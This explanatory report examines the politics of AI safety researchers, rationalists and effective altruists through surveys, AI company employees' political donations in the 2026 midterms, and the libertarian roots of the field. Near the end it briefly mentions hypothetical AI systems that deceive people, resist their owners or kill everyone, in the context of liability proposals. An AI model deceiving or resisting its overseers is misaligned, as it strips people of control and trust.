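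Many respondents to these surveys have some connection to AI safety. In 2024, 24% considered themselves members of the AI alignment community and another 29% said "sorta". For effective altruism, the figures were 26% and 31%. The published totals don't show those groups' politics separately, and people can consider themselves members of the "alignment community" because they read about it.

LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of polls on the site, includes a further census that opened in December 2025 but no results from it.

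### Readers of Astral Codex Ten

The largest samples come from Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who ran most of the early LessWrong surveys. *ACX Survey Results 2024* reports 5,981 respondents, more than twenty times as many as the LessWrong survey had that year. Nearly 70% placed themselves on the left half of a left-right scale. The most common label they chose was "liberal", followed by "social democratic" and "libertarian".

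Most of these readers are not committed rationalists. About 13% say they identify as a LessWronger or rationalist, 44% say "sorta" and 44% say no. For effective altruism the figures are 12%, 33% and 55%. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (Screwtape, 2025) treats the blog's readers and LessWrong's users as interchangeable approximations of the rationalist community, which is convenient because the blog's sample is much larger. This substitution is risky on politics, because readers who identified with LessWrong in the 2024 data leaned a little further left than the readership as a whole. They were more likely to be liberal and more likely to be libertarian, and much less likely to be conservative, neoreactionary (opposed to democracy and in favour of something like monarchy) or alt-right.

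Effective altruists among the readers were further left still. Almost half called themselves liberal, 30.5% social democratic, 15.3% libertarian and 4% conservative, while three people chose alt-right and five neoreactionary. On the left-right scale, though, 16.4% were right of centre, most of them only slightly. Conservatives, neoreactionaries and the alt-right together made up at most about 6%, so at least 10% were right of centre under some other label. Many of these were presumably libertarians.

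Differences in the answer options help to explain why the libertarian share varies so much between surveys. It was 7.3% in the 2024 EA Survey, 15.3% among effective altruists who read Astral Codex Ten, and 27.5% on LessWrong. The EA Survey lists "libertarian" alongside "centre" and "centre-right", so a moderate libertarian could reasonably choose any of the three. The Astral Codex Ten survey has separate questions for political position and label, and the LessWrong survey has no centre option. Both differences would raise the libertarian share even if the same people answered all three surveys.

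Effective altruists who read Astral Codex Ten, a rationalist blog, are likely to be more rationalist than other effective altruists. But within the blog's own sample, where everyone answered the same question, LessWrong members were more libertarian than other readers. The difference between the two movements is therefore probably real, but smaller than the gap between 7% and 27% suggests. Only a direct poll of AI safety researchers, such as AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, can show which movement they resemble more.

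### Have rationalists moved to the right?

Some rationalists think their community has drifted rightward over the past ten years. One first said it was becoming right-wing, then withdrew that as a strong overstatement and argued for a small but noticeable shift, perhaps from 15% right-wing to 20%. The evidence was mostly about what people discuss. Rationalists now link more often to right-wing writers such as Richard Hanania, seem quieter about some left-wing causes, and trust government less and free markets more. Growing pronatalism, the belief that people should have more children, also seemed to be reopening arguments about abortion and gay rights that the community had once considered settled.

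A sceptic replied that none of this was new. LessWrong had discussed the neoreactionary blogger Mencius Moldbug and the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan in its early years, and the typical rationalist already had strong libertarian sympathies a decade ago. In the sceptic's view, the change was that rationalists had spent some years arguing mainly against "wokeness", which made them look more right-wing than they were. The sceptic also pointed out that the share of liberals in the LessWrong surveys had stayed about the same, and guessed that Donald Trump had led fewer rationalists to vote Republican.

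LessWrong surveys give little evidence that people who distrust government are becoming more common on the site. The share of respondents who chose "libertarian", the label that would suit such people best, fell from 32% in 2011 to 27% in 2024, though some of the fall may be because the later survey offered more labels. The combined share on the left (liberals, social democrats, socialists, greens and communists) was 62% in 2011, 65% in 2023 and 63% in 2024.

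Only the conservative share points the other way, rising from 2.8% in 2011 to 5.0% in 2024. But it was only 2.0% in 2023, and the 2024 figure represents 13 people, about six more than the 2011 rate would have produced. In an opt-in survey of a few hundred people, that difference could simply reflect who happened to see the link.

A shift as small as the one proposed would also be very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 20% at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 900 randomly chosen people in each of two surveys. Every LessWrong survey from 2011 to 2016 had that many respondents, but later ones have had far fewer. The sceptic concluded that a change of this size needs no special explanation, because chance could easily produce it. That is fair, but it also means that the LessWrong surveys can't rule out a small drift.

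Astral Codex Ten's reader surveys show one recent move to the right. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 7.4% of 5,975 respondents viewed Trump favourably, compared with 4.3% a year earlier. With samples this large, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. But more than nine in ten respondents still did not view him favourably, even though he had just won an election with about half the American vote. Approval of one politician over one year is also weak evidence about political change over a decade, particularly since most of these readers don't call themselves rationalists without qualification.

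The same survey suggests that an attentive reader might perceive a bigger shift than the data show because the people who comment about crime are a poor sample of the blog's readers. Alexander had the impression from the comments that readers wanted the harshest possible punishments for crime. But 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. Most also preferred to leave a homeless encampment alone, apart from arresting people who harassed others and, in one popular version of the answer, institutionalizing the mentally ill.

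The links and arguments that prompted the worry about LessWrong could similarly come from a few active members, who can change what a forum discusses without any change in the politics of its membership. In the 2023 census, respondents were close to neutral on whether a woke culture had taken over academia and suppressed dissent, averaging 3.2 out of 5. They agreed more strongly that climate science was critically important because of global warming (3.9), and on average disagreed that the government knows how to balance costs and benefits (2.0).

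## What do surveys of AI safety researchers themselves show?

Alignment researchers seem to lean left, though less than effective altruists do, and hardly any call themselves conservative. The main evidence comes from AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. In February 2024 it posted an open invitation on LessWrong, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, and about 125 people responded. It also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, and reported the results of both surveys in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

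| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | about 125 | about 250 |
| Progressive to some extent | about 55% | about 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people (3.2%) | 2 people (0.8%) |
| Neither | about 42% | about 19% |
| Men for each woman | almost 9 | about 2 |
| Age of the majority | under 30 | over 30 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap in the share of progressives. For random samples of these sizes, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 15 to 35 points. The difference in sex ratio also explains little of the gap. Women made up roughly a tenth of the alignment sample and a third of the other sample, so even if women were 20 points more likely than men to be progressive, that would account for about five points.

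The two groups differ mainly in the share of people who were neither progressive nor conservative, which was 42% among alignment researchers and about half that among effective altruists. Many respondents wrote in their own labels, which AE Studio grouped under "Other". Some of the 42% are probably libertarians, given how common that label is on LessWrong. The surveys don't show that conservatives are more common in alignment. If the six conservatives had been distributed at random among all 375 respondents, four or more would have been alignment researchers about one time in ten.

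On these figures, alignment researchers look more like LessWrong users, 63% of whom chose a left-wing label in 2024, than like the effective altruists AE Studio surveyed. However, AE Studio recruited its alignment researchers through LessWrong, which may partly explain the resemblance. University safety researchers who never read the site were unlikely to see the invitation.

### What four conservatives in 125 can show

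If the 125 respondents are treated as a random sample, the four conservatives among them give a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 8% for the true conservative share. If the true share were 0.9%, only one sample in 40 would contain four or more conservatives. If it were 8%, only one in 40 would contain four or fewer. The usual margin-of-error formula gives 0.1% to 6.3%, but it works badly for rare answers, and its range would include negative numbers if there were two conservatives instead of four.

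Even 8% would be only half the 16% of machine learning researchers who placed themselves right of the midpoint in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. The comparison is loose, because libertarians might place themselves slightly right of the midpoint but not call themselves conservative.

The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, and this sample was opt-in. If conservatives in the field were half as likely as everyone else to respond, the best estimate would be about 6%, with an interval of about 2% to 15%. Conservatives would still be a small minority, but their share could be several times the survey's estimate.

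### Who answered

AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. In the alignment survey, researchers were eligible if they had current grant funding. Respondents directed 93 of these donations, including 37 to AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on alignment projects. One respondent, Williams, had heard about the survey in the camp's Slack workspace when the camp's funding was in doubt, and took part largely so that the camp would get the $40. Williams was unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 participants had said they were involved with the camp, and that the camp's public appeal for money might explain the donations.

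Another LessWrong user quit the questionnaire partway through because it seemed long and poorly worded. The user expected the people who finished it to be more junior than "alignment researcher" implies, and the organisations they led to be small or informal. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed the employers respondents had named, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR.

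The list of employers is weak evidence of balance, because one respondent was enough to put an organisation on it. Google DeepMind, which has one of the larger safety teams, is not on the list, though respondents could keep their employer private. About 22 respondents (18%) said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. That is nearly one for every organisation on the list, which fits the critic's suspicion that some of these organisations were tiny. Only about 40% of respondents had been involved for two years or more. Most respondents probably did work on alignment, but the survey may represent recent arrivals better than the field's established figures.

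Experience seems to have affected at least one politically relevant answer. Using AE Studio's online tool, Williams found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with 75% of those who had not. AE Studio says its main results hold when it filters the sample in different ways. The *alignment survey dashboard*, a public code repository, contains the anonymised answers, so anyone can check this.

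Other polls define the field differently. The panel of 15 alignment researchers in *Community polls on alignment controversies II* includes Scott Alexander, a blogger, and Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University. A random sample of 15 people would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 25 percentage points on an evenly split question.

### A dispute over the second sample

Rethink Priorities surveys effective altruists on a much larger scale than AE Studio did, so its results provide a check on AE Studio's recruitment. In its 2024 EA Survey, 4.5% of respondents leaned right. At that rate, about 11 of the 250 effective altruists in AE Studio's survey would have leaned right, but only two called themselves conservative. Some of the difference must come from the labels, since someone on the centre-right may not identify as conservative.

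AE Studio reported that effective altruists considered AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. An analyst at Rethink Priorities publicly objected that in the much larger EA Survey, global poverty ranked only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare ranked well behind both. The most engaged respondents also gave AI risk a higher priority than the rest did.

AE Studio attributed the conflict to a difference in samples. It had looked for people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, while the EA Survey also reached people with looser ties to the movement. But AI risk and biosecurity still ranked highest when Rethink Priorities looked only at respondents who worked for EA organisations (more than 500 people) or did direct work on a cause (more than 800), so a difference in commitment can't explain the disagreement.

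The wording probably explains some of the difference between the results. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, while Rethink Priorities asked how much priority it should have, and someone who finds every cause promising still can't put them all first. AE Studio later replaced the word "lukewarm" in its headline about longtermism but stood by the finding.

The charities respondents chose suggest that recruitment mattered too. Of the 164 donations effective altruists directed, 81 went to animal charities and funds. Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, received 31, almost as many as GiveWell's fund for its top charities. If word of the survey spread through animal advocacy groups, as it did through AI Safety Camp's Slack, the sample would have contained too many people who prioritize animal welfare. It could also have contained too many progressives, if animal advocates are further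 left than other effective altruists. A similar bias in the sample of alignment researchers would be harder to detect without a larger survey to compare with AE Studio's.

### Tradition, compassion and liberty

Both surveys included an updated version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. AE Studio scored it on three dimensions instead of the usual five, following earlier research that used factor analysis to find groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. Traditionalism covers respect for authority, loyalty and social stability. Compassion covers empathy, care for the vulnerable, and fairness based on need rather than status. Liberty covers personal freedom, resistance to heavy government control and the right to personal wealth.

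Alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, as one would expect of people on the left. Their liberty scores varied much more and showed no libertarian consensus. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe a roughly bell-shaped spread, with most people near the middle and a slight tilt towards liberty.

Effective altruists scored higher than alignment researchers on compassion and slightly lower on liberty. AE Studio reports both differences as highly significant, but the size of the liberty gap is uncertain. If the samples were 125 and 250 people, the published test statistic would imply almost no difference, with a randomly chosen alignment researcher outscoring a randomly chosen effective altruist only 51% of the time. The result can be significant only if the analysis used noticeably fewer people. AE Studio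 says in a footnote that belonging to either community does not help much in predicting how highly someone values liberty.

More than 60% of the alignment researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Berg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each person's answer from their personality and moral scores, and the liberty score contributed more than any other. This ranking measures only how useful each score was for prediction, so it doesn't show whether researchers who valued liberty more were more or less likely to support a pause.

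The statement is also ambiguous. The same reader pointed out that it combines two policies, so a person who wants slower progress but opposes a halt could still agree. AE Studio replied that the combination did no harm because it had wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide on the pause. A researcher with strong libertarian views might support a pause agreed between companies but reject the same pause if a government imposed it, and Berg and colleagues suggest a follow-up on this point.

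### Does the shortage of conservatives matter?

Berg and colleagues worry that having so few conservatives could cause the same problems in alignment as in academia, especially as more of the field's work turns to policy. The survey can support only part of this argument because it covered technical researchers, not the people who write policy or meet legislators, who may have somewhat different politics. Among 719 applicants to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, AI governance was the research interest that attracted women most disproportionately, and American women are on average further left than men.

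AE Studio's *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published in November 2024 after Donald Trump's election victory, combines the two samples and notes that more than 98% of respondents did not identify as conservative. It calls for more genuine conservatives to explain AI risk to Republican lawmakers. AE Studio had an interest in the outcome, since it was also urging the government to fund neglected approaches to alignment, which it acknowledges is its own line of work. Geoffrey Miller (2025), in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, similarly argues that most people in AI safety advocacy lean left and overlook possible allies on the right. This is one campaigner's impression, but it concerns the people who try to influence policy.

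Readers of AE Studio's article disagreed about why conservatives were so scarce. One blamed the expectation in rationalist circles that people use each other's preferred pronouns, but accepted that a movement centred in California would lean left anyway. Another blamed the militant atheism of LessWrong's early writings, which treated religion as the prime example of irrational belief. A third approved of the atheism because it kept out people who would come only to argue that machines have no souls, but thought the community should also criticise bad ideas on the left.

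The timing favours lack of religion over conflict about pronouns as an explanation, since only 2.8% of LessWrong respondents chose a conservative label in 2011, well before such conflict became common. But lack of religion probably doesn't fully explain the shortage of conservatives. Machine learning researchers are also very secular, yet 16% of those Dreksler and colleagues surveyed placed themselves on the right.

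## What do donations by AI company employees reveal?

AI company employees who donate to candidates in races where AI is an issue give almost entirely to Democrats. Their donations are a useful check on the small surveys of safety researchers, because the records include donors whether or not they would answer a survey. But there are few donors, and a handful of very large gifts dominate the totals.

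### Who appears in the records

Anyone can search the federal filings for "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" and find employees whose gifts to a campaign or committee passed the $200 reporting threshold. Many AI researchers won't appear because foreigners without permanent residence are banned from donating. At least two thirds of the North American residents in Dreksler and colleagues' survey had come from elsewhere, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents.

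Job titles do little to identify researchers, because donors describe their own jobs and many write "member of technical staff", which covers both engineers and scientists. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at Anthropic until May 2026, appears in different filings as "Researcher", "Technical Staff" and "Member of Technical Staff (Manager)". The listed employer can also be wrong. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* mentions $17,500 listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. That equals almost 6% of the OpenAI total in the same analysis.

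### About 70 donors at Anthropic

Transformer found that by the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI employees had made 162 worth more than $300,000. The average Anthropic donor gave over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. Half of them gave $6,500 or less, while the three largest donors together gave at least $285,000, nearly a third of the Anthropic total.

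The median gift from Anthropic employees was $3,500, the most the law lets an individual give a candidate for each election, primary and general.

The leading recipients were two Democrats running for Congress who had written state AI laws. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and the main author of the RAISE Act, received $186,000. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who led the effort to pass a similar law, SB 53, received more than $110,000. Together they received about a third of the Anthropic money, and the analysis does not divide the rest by party.

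Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appear to work on safety. Bores and Wiener also received money from employees of Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the Alignment Research Center. Posters in several LessWrong threads urged readers to support candidates like them. The donations are therefore better evidence about people in or near AI safety than about the labs' whole workforce, which includes recruiters, accountants and salespeople.

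### Two networks with arms in both parties

Much larger sums go to super PACs, political action committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on advertising as long as they don't coordinate with campaigns. Two rival super PAC networks fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million, mostly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the group would support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the industry. The group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission.

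Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, its Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and a third super PAC, also called Public First, works with both parties. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from using the money on elections. The nonprofit had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). It doesn't have to name its donors, so any AI researchers who gave to it directly are missing from the public record.

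Neither network is a party operation. In mid-2026, Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending, reported that Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. Nearly all of the $8 million must have been spent on the Democratic primary in which Bores was running, so it doesn't show a general preference for Republicans. The network's donors are also politically mixed. The Brennan Center lists Ron Conway, an investor who supported Kamala Harris in 2024, and Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who gave $1 million to a group supporting Donald Trump.

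Public First's network has also spent money both for and against Republicans. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that its spending included $263,000 for Senator Pete Ricketts and $960,000 for Rhett Marques in their Republican primaries, and $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado.

Bores's primary, in New York's 12th district, was the most expensive of the fights. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for or against Bores, out of the $50.7 million that the two networks put into primaries. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher totals, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result can hardly count as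 a vote against regulating AI.

Wiener won in November, beating Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Manny Rutinel, the third candidate to whom Anthropic staff gave large sums, unseated Evans in Colorado. Elsewhere most Republicans in close races lost, whichever network had backed them. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so the results probably reflect the national swing more than the appeal of either side's position on AI.

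### OpenAI staff against OpenAI's president

Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, compared this with OpenAI employees' donations between January 2025 and June 2026 and found that the leading donors among them had backed the other side.

Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000 directly. Two gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, another super PAC in the same race. These donations total $491,000, but at most three people gave the $405,000 that went to the super PACs. Seventeen employees also gave $93,000 to Wiener. OpenAI's leaders had publicly opposed his earlier AI bill, SB 1047.

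The two sides opposed each other again in North Carolina. Leading the Future spent $509,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary for a House seat, and Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the general election, which she lost.

At Anthropic, staff and management gave to the same causes. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and five employees together gave about $2.2 million. Another employee, the machine learning researcher Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC. At Google DeepMind, staff gave at least $320,000 to federal races, including $250,000 from one software engineer to Public First.

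OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that employees who donate speak only for themselves. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who has introduced an AI safety bill.

The filings show that a few dozen people at OpenAI cared enough about AI regulation to openly oppose Brockman, the company's president, but that is not enough to conclude that the workforce as a whole opposes him. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors are a subset with strong opinions, money to spare and presumably secure jobs. Employees who agree with Brockman have little reason to add $3,500 to a fund that already has tens of millions. Those who disagree have more reason to give, but the public record of their names and employer is a reason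 not to.

### Is it the party or the issue?

A donation to Bores or Wiener is weak evidence of whether the donor wanted Democrats to control Congress. Both men were running in heavily Democratic districts, and Wiener's final opponent was another Democrat, so the party would have held the seats anyway. Someone in San Francisco who gives the legal maximum to one of several Democrats in a Manhattan primary presumably cares about something that separates the candidates, and for most of these donors it was surely AI. The motives of Wiener's donors are less clear because he had other Silicon Valley backers, including a separate super PAC called Abundant Future, to which Citation Needed traces $4 million.

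Rutinel is different. Colorado's 8th district was competitive, and a gift there could serve the donor's party and views on AI at once.

A better test is whether the donors also support Republicans who favour AI rules. According to later figures in *Anthropic*, a page in Transformer's tracker of election filings, the company's staff gave $5.29 million to AI-related recipients. Six people, including Amodei, gave about three quarters of that.

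| Recipient | From Anthropic staff | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | $3.15 million | Both parties |
| Dream NYC | $790,000 | Bores |
| Bores's campaign | $263,000 | Democrat |
| Wiener's campaign | $202,199 | Democrat |
| Rutinel's campaign | $191,863 | Democrat |
| Four other campaigns | $123,100 | Democrats |
| AnthroPAC | $360,074 | Both parties |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $105,000 | Republicans |
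| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $100,000 | Democrats |

The seven campaigns, all for Democrats, received $780,162. The only money earmarked for Republicans was $105,000 for Defending Our Values, with $100,000 from Leike and $5,000 from a colleague. Republicans got about 6% of the money tied to one party if Dream NYC, which existed to help Bores, counts as Democratic, and about 2% if Public First's $3.15 million does too. Including Public First is arguably fairer, because it mainly backed Bores in 2026 and Amodei's gift came in May, a month before the primary.

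Leike's gifts show how the two motives can combine. He gave $100,000 each to Public First's Republican and Democratic arms, as you would expect from a donor who wants AI rules regardless of which party passes them. But his gifts to individual candidates in the tracker all went to Democrats.

AnthroPAC, a committee that Anthropic employees fund voluntarily, instead splits its donations almost evenly between the parties. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) lists $198,250 in donations to candidates by 1 December. The entries add up to $104,000 for 43 Republicans and $94,250 for 38 Democrats. The committee also gave $15,000 to each of the four committees that run the parties' House and Senate campaigns. Its recipients range from Chuck Schumer to the conservative senator Tom Cotton, which looks like the usual corporate practice of staying on good terms with whoever holds power. Whoever runs the committee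 chooses the recipients, so the even split doesn't reveal the donors' preferences. Still, people expected it to support both parties from the start, and dozens of employees gave the full $5,000, which strong partisans probably wouldn't have done.

Donations from staff at other technology companies provide a rough baseline. Pardes and Burke's *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* found that 15% of donations from staff at Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans in the 2022 midterm cycle, a larger share than in the previous two cycles. For 2026, Transformer lists $274,451 in donations from Google staff to candidates in AI-related races. Republicans received 7% of that total, nearly all of which went to Ricketts.

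| Donors | Gifts counted | Share to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at four large technology firms, 2022 | All candidates and PACs | 15% |
| Google staff, 2026 | Candidates in AI-related races | 7% |
| Anthropic staff, 2026 | Candidates in AI-related races | 0% |
| Anthropic staff, 2026 | The same, plus super PACs tied to one party or candidate | 6% |
| AnthroPAC, 2026 | All candidates | 52% |

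If Anthropic's staff had divided their gifts to candidates as the four firms' staff did in 2022, Republicans would have received about $117,000. The comparison is rough because the first row covers every kind of recipient. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the tracker covers a curated set of committees with known ties to the AI industry. An Anthropic engineer's gift to the Democratic National Committee, or to a Republican with no part in the AI debate, would not appear in the later rows.

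Ricketts, a Republican, is the most telling case. He had Public First's support, and Google staff gave him $18,500, so a pro-safety donor at Anthropic could easily have found him, but the tracker shows no personal gift to him from anyone at the company. This suggests that these donors choose among Democrats based on AI policy, but that whether they support a candidate at all still depends largely on party. However, a shortage of suitable Republicans could produce much the same result. The best-known state AI laws came from New York and California, where Democrats control the legislatures, so the candidates with the strongest records on AI were bound to be Democrats.

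### Whose $200 million?

In March 2026, during the Trump administration's conflict with Anthropic, the conservative news site Breitbart reported that donors connected to Anthropic had made more than $200 million in political donations, 99.8% of which went to Democrats.

The figure depends on whose donations are counted. An earlier version, in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, included gifts by Anthropic's chief executive, board members and investors. The largest gift it lists is $38 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, had given more than $20 million to Democrats before joining Anthropic's board in May 2025. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, gave $5.6 million to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign, a year before investing in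 Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and the only one of these donors who works at the company, had given about $214,000, or 0.1% of the $174 million.

Donations by ordinary employees have little effect on a total this large. All the staff donations that Transformer found up to the end of March 2026 come to about 0.4% of $200 million. Even if all of that money had gone to Republicans, the Democratic share of Breitbart's total would have been about 99.4% instead of 99.8%. The figure is therefore no evidence about the politics of Anthropic's researchers, though it does fairly describe some very rich Democrats who invested in the company or sit on its board.

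A similar total for OpenAI would mislead in the other direction. Transformer's *OpenAI*, an early snapshot, lists $12.6 million in staff donations, more than 99% of which was a single gift from Brockman to Leading the Future. The rest went to three Democrats, nearly all of it to Wiener and Bores.

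## Which libertarian and techno-optimist ideas are found in and around AI safety?

AI safety has libertarian beginnings, though many people in the field now give money to Democrats in the hope of getting AI regulated. In the 1990s, several thinkers discussed AI risk on mailing lists for people who strongly supported free markets and hoped to live for centuries, and later made it a research subject. Libertarian ideas are still common around AI safety, and the field's fiercest opponents also draw on them.

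### The extropians

Max More and Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988, and a mailing list followed in 1991. Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome ageing and the limits of the human body and brain. Most were also libertarians. One of their founding principles was "spontaneous order", the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for arrangements, such as market prices, that emerge from many people's choices without anyone designing them. Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson posted on the list, as did Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, whose work on digital money contributed to Bitcoin.

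The extropians' politics fitted well with their hopes for technology, though neither requires the other. Someone who hopes to live to 200 has a personal reason to resent a regulator that takes ten years to approve a drug. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to give transhumanism an academic footing without the extropians' politics. James Hughes, who later ran it, wanted to combine human enhancement with universal healthcare. By then the extropians themselves had replaced "spontaneous order" in their list of principles with the milder "open society".

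Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the extropian mailing list in his teens and at first wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. He founded the Singularity Institute with two supporters in 2000 to build it. Within a few years he had decided that a superhuman AI with carelessly chosen goals would probably kill everyone, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to preventing that. The present dispute between AI safety advocates and accelerationists therefore began as a disagreement among transhumanists.

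Hanson's influence was more intellectual than partisan. He had long promoted prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In 2006 he started the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky wrote many of LessWrong's founding essays. In 2008 the two argued there about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought one system in one laboratory might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many firms that buy, copy and combine each other's partial improvements, so that no single project could get far ahead. This is recognisably a market economist's argument, and it makes a sudden loss of control look less likely. Hanson was both the best-known libertarian economist in the community's early history and its best-known internal sceptic about AI doom.

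### Peter Thiel and the neoreactionaries

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of the Singularity Institute's largest early donors and gave it more than $1.6 million from 2006 onwards. He also gave $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which hoped to build floating cities outside the control of any government. In a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute's online journal, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. The founders of DeepMind met Thiel at the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and he became one of their first investors.

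The alliance did not last, because Thiel wanted faster technological progress and the institute's researchers increasingly wanted progress in AI to stop. *Capitalising on Catastrophe* (Toscano, 2026), a hostile essay about the technology industry's right wing, mentions Thiel's warnings of an Antichrist in the guise of the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. According to press reports, Thiel named Yudkowsky alongside Thunberg in his 2025 lectures on this idea. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the Democratic Party's largest donors, has meanwhile become a far bigger funder of AI safety than Thiel ever was. Funders' politics do not reveal those of the researchers, since the field did not move from the radical right to the centre-left when its funding changed.

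Thiel is also a link between the institute and neoreaction, because his venture fund backed the software company of Curtis Yarvin, the programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. From 2007 Yarvin argued that states should be run like companies, with a chief executive who answers to shareholders instead of voters. He left comments on *Overcoming Bias*, and some LessWrong readers went on to read his blog. In 2013 Michael Anissimov, a former media director of the Singularity Institute, helped launch a neoreactionary blog called *More Right*, a play on LessWrong's name.

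The community answered mostly with argument. When a journalist connected LessWrong to *More Right*, Yudkowsky replied that the two sites had no tie and that LessWrong had always been explicitly in favour of the Enlightenment. Scott Alexander first wrote a long, sympathetic summary of neoreactionary thought to check that he understood it, and then wrote an even longer rebuttal. The *Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013) checked neoreactionary claims about crime, war and the stability of monarchies against historical data. Critics think this treatment gave a fringe movement an audience and some respectability it would not otherwise have had. They may be right, but the community's surveys suggest that the movement won few converts among readers.

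### Two libertarian views of AI regulation

Libertarians generally hold that people may do as they like with their own bodies and property as long as they do not harm others without their consent. A libertarian who thinks that advanced AI could kill a great many people can compare an AI developer to someone who stores explosives in the cellar. The neighbours never agreed to the risk, and they get little of the profit. On this view, a rule against reckless development is no more paternalistic than a law against assault, because both protect people from harm by others.

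Libertarian principles are hard to apply to risk because almost every activity imposes some risk on somebody. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick struggled with this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A ban on all risk would rule out driving, but a rule that applies only after harm is done does nothing for people who have been killed. Nozick allowed bans on sufficiently dangerous activities if the people disadvantaged by the ban were compensated, but he had no formula for deciding how dangerous an activity had to be. Two libertarians with the same principles may therefore disagree completely about AI because one puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other at one in a million.

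Libertarians who do want rules often prefer liability (making people pay for the damage they cause) to licensing. The main reason is that liability does not require lawmakers to guess in advance which systems will be dangerous, as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025). He points to California's SB 1047, a failed bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million.

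Hanson worked out a version for AI in a 2023 post called *Foom Liability*. A developer would owe damages of D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm done, M is a minimum amount, F is a penalty factor greater than 1, and N is how many of eight listed warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include an AI that improves itself, deceives people or resists its owners. If M + H is $10 million and F is 2, an accident with none of the signs would cost the developer $10 million, and one with five of them would cost $320 million. The purpose is to make companies pay heavily for near misses, because nobody would be left to sue if an AI killed everyone.

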